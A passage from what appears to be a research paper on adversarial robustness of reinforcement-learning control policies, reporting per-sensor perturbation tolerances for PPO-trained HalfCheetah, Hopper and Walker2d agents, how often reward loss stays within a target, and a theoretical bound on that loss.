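| HalfCheetah, PPO | 253.5 | 17.2 | 34.2 |
| HalfCheetah, SA-PPO-SGLD | 1.4 | 4.2 | 22.4 |
| Hopper, ATLA-PPO | 78.7 | 24.5 | 127.7 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 139.0 | 60.5 | 105.6 |
| Walker2d, ATLA-PPO | 125.7 | 7.9 | 12.3 |

On HalfCheetah, a uniform tolerance of 0.1 is harmless for one policy but reduces another's discounted reward of 421.5 by more than half. The tolerances computed for each policy keep both losses below the target. Across all 48 combinations of robot, training method and target, the loss was within the target in 77 per cent of cases and within 1.25 times the target in 85 per cent. Removing the penalty raised the loss for HalfCheetah with PPO and a target of 20 from 17.2 to 285.3.

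These sets help find the sensors a policy depends on most, but they do not certify the policy, because a stronger attack than the four tested could cause a larger loss. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how far the loss can exceed the target, but this limit grows as 1/(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty weight of 0.15, it is about 3.3 million times the square of the policy's largest advantage, which is the most that any single action can change the expected reward.
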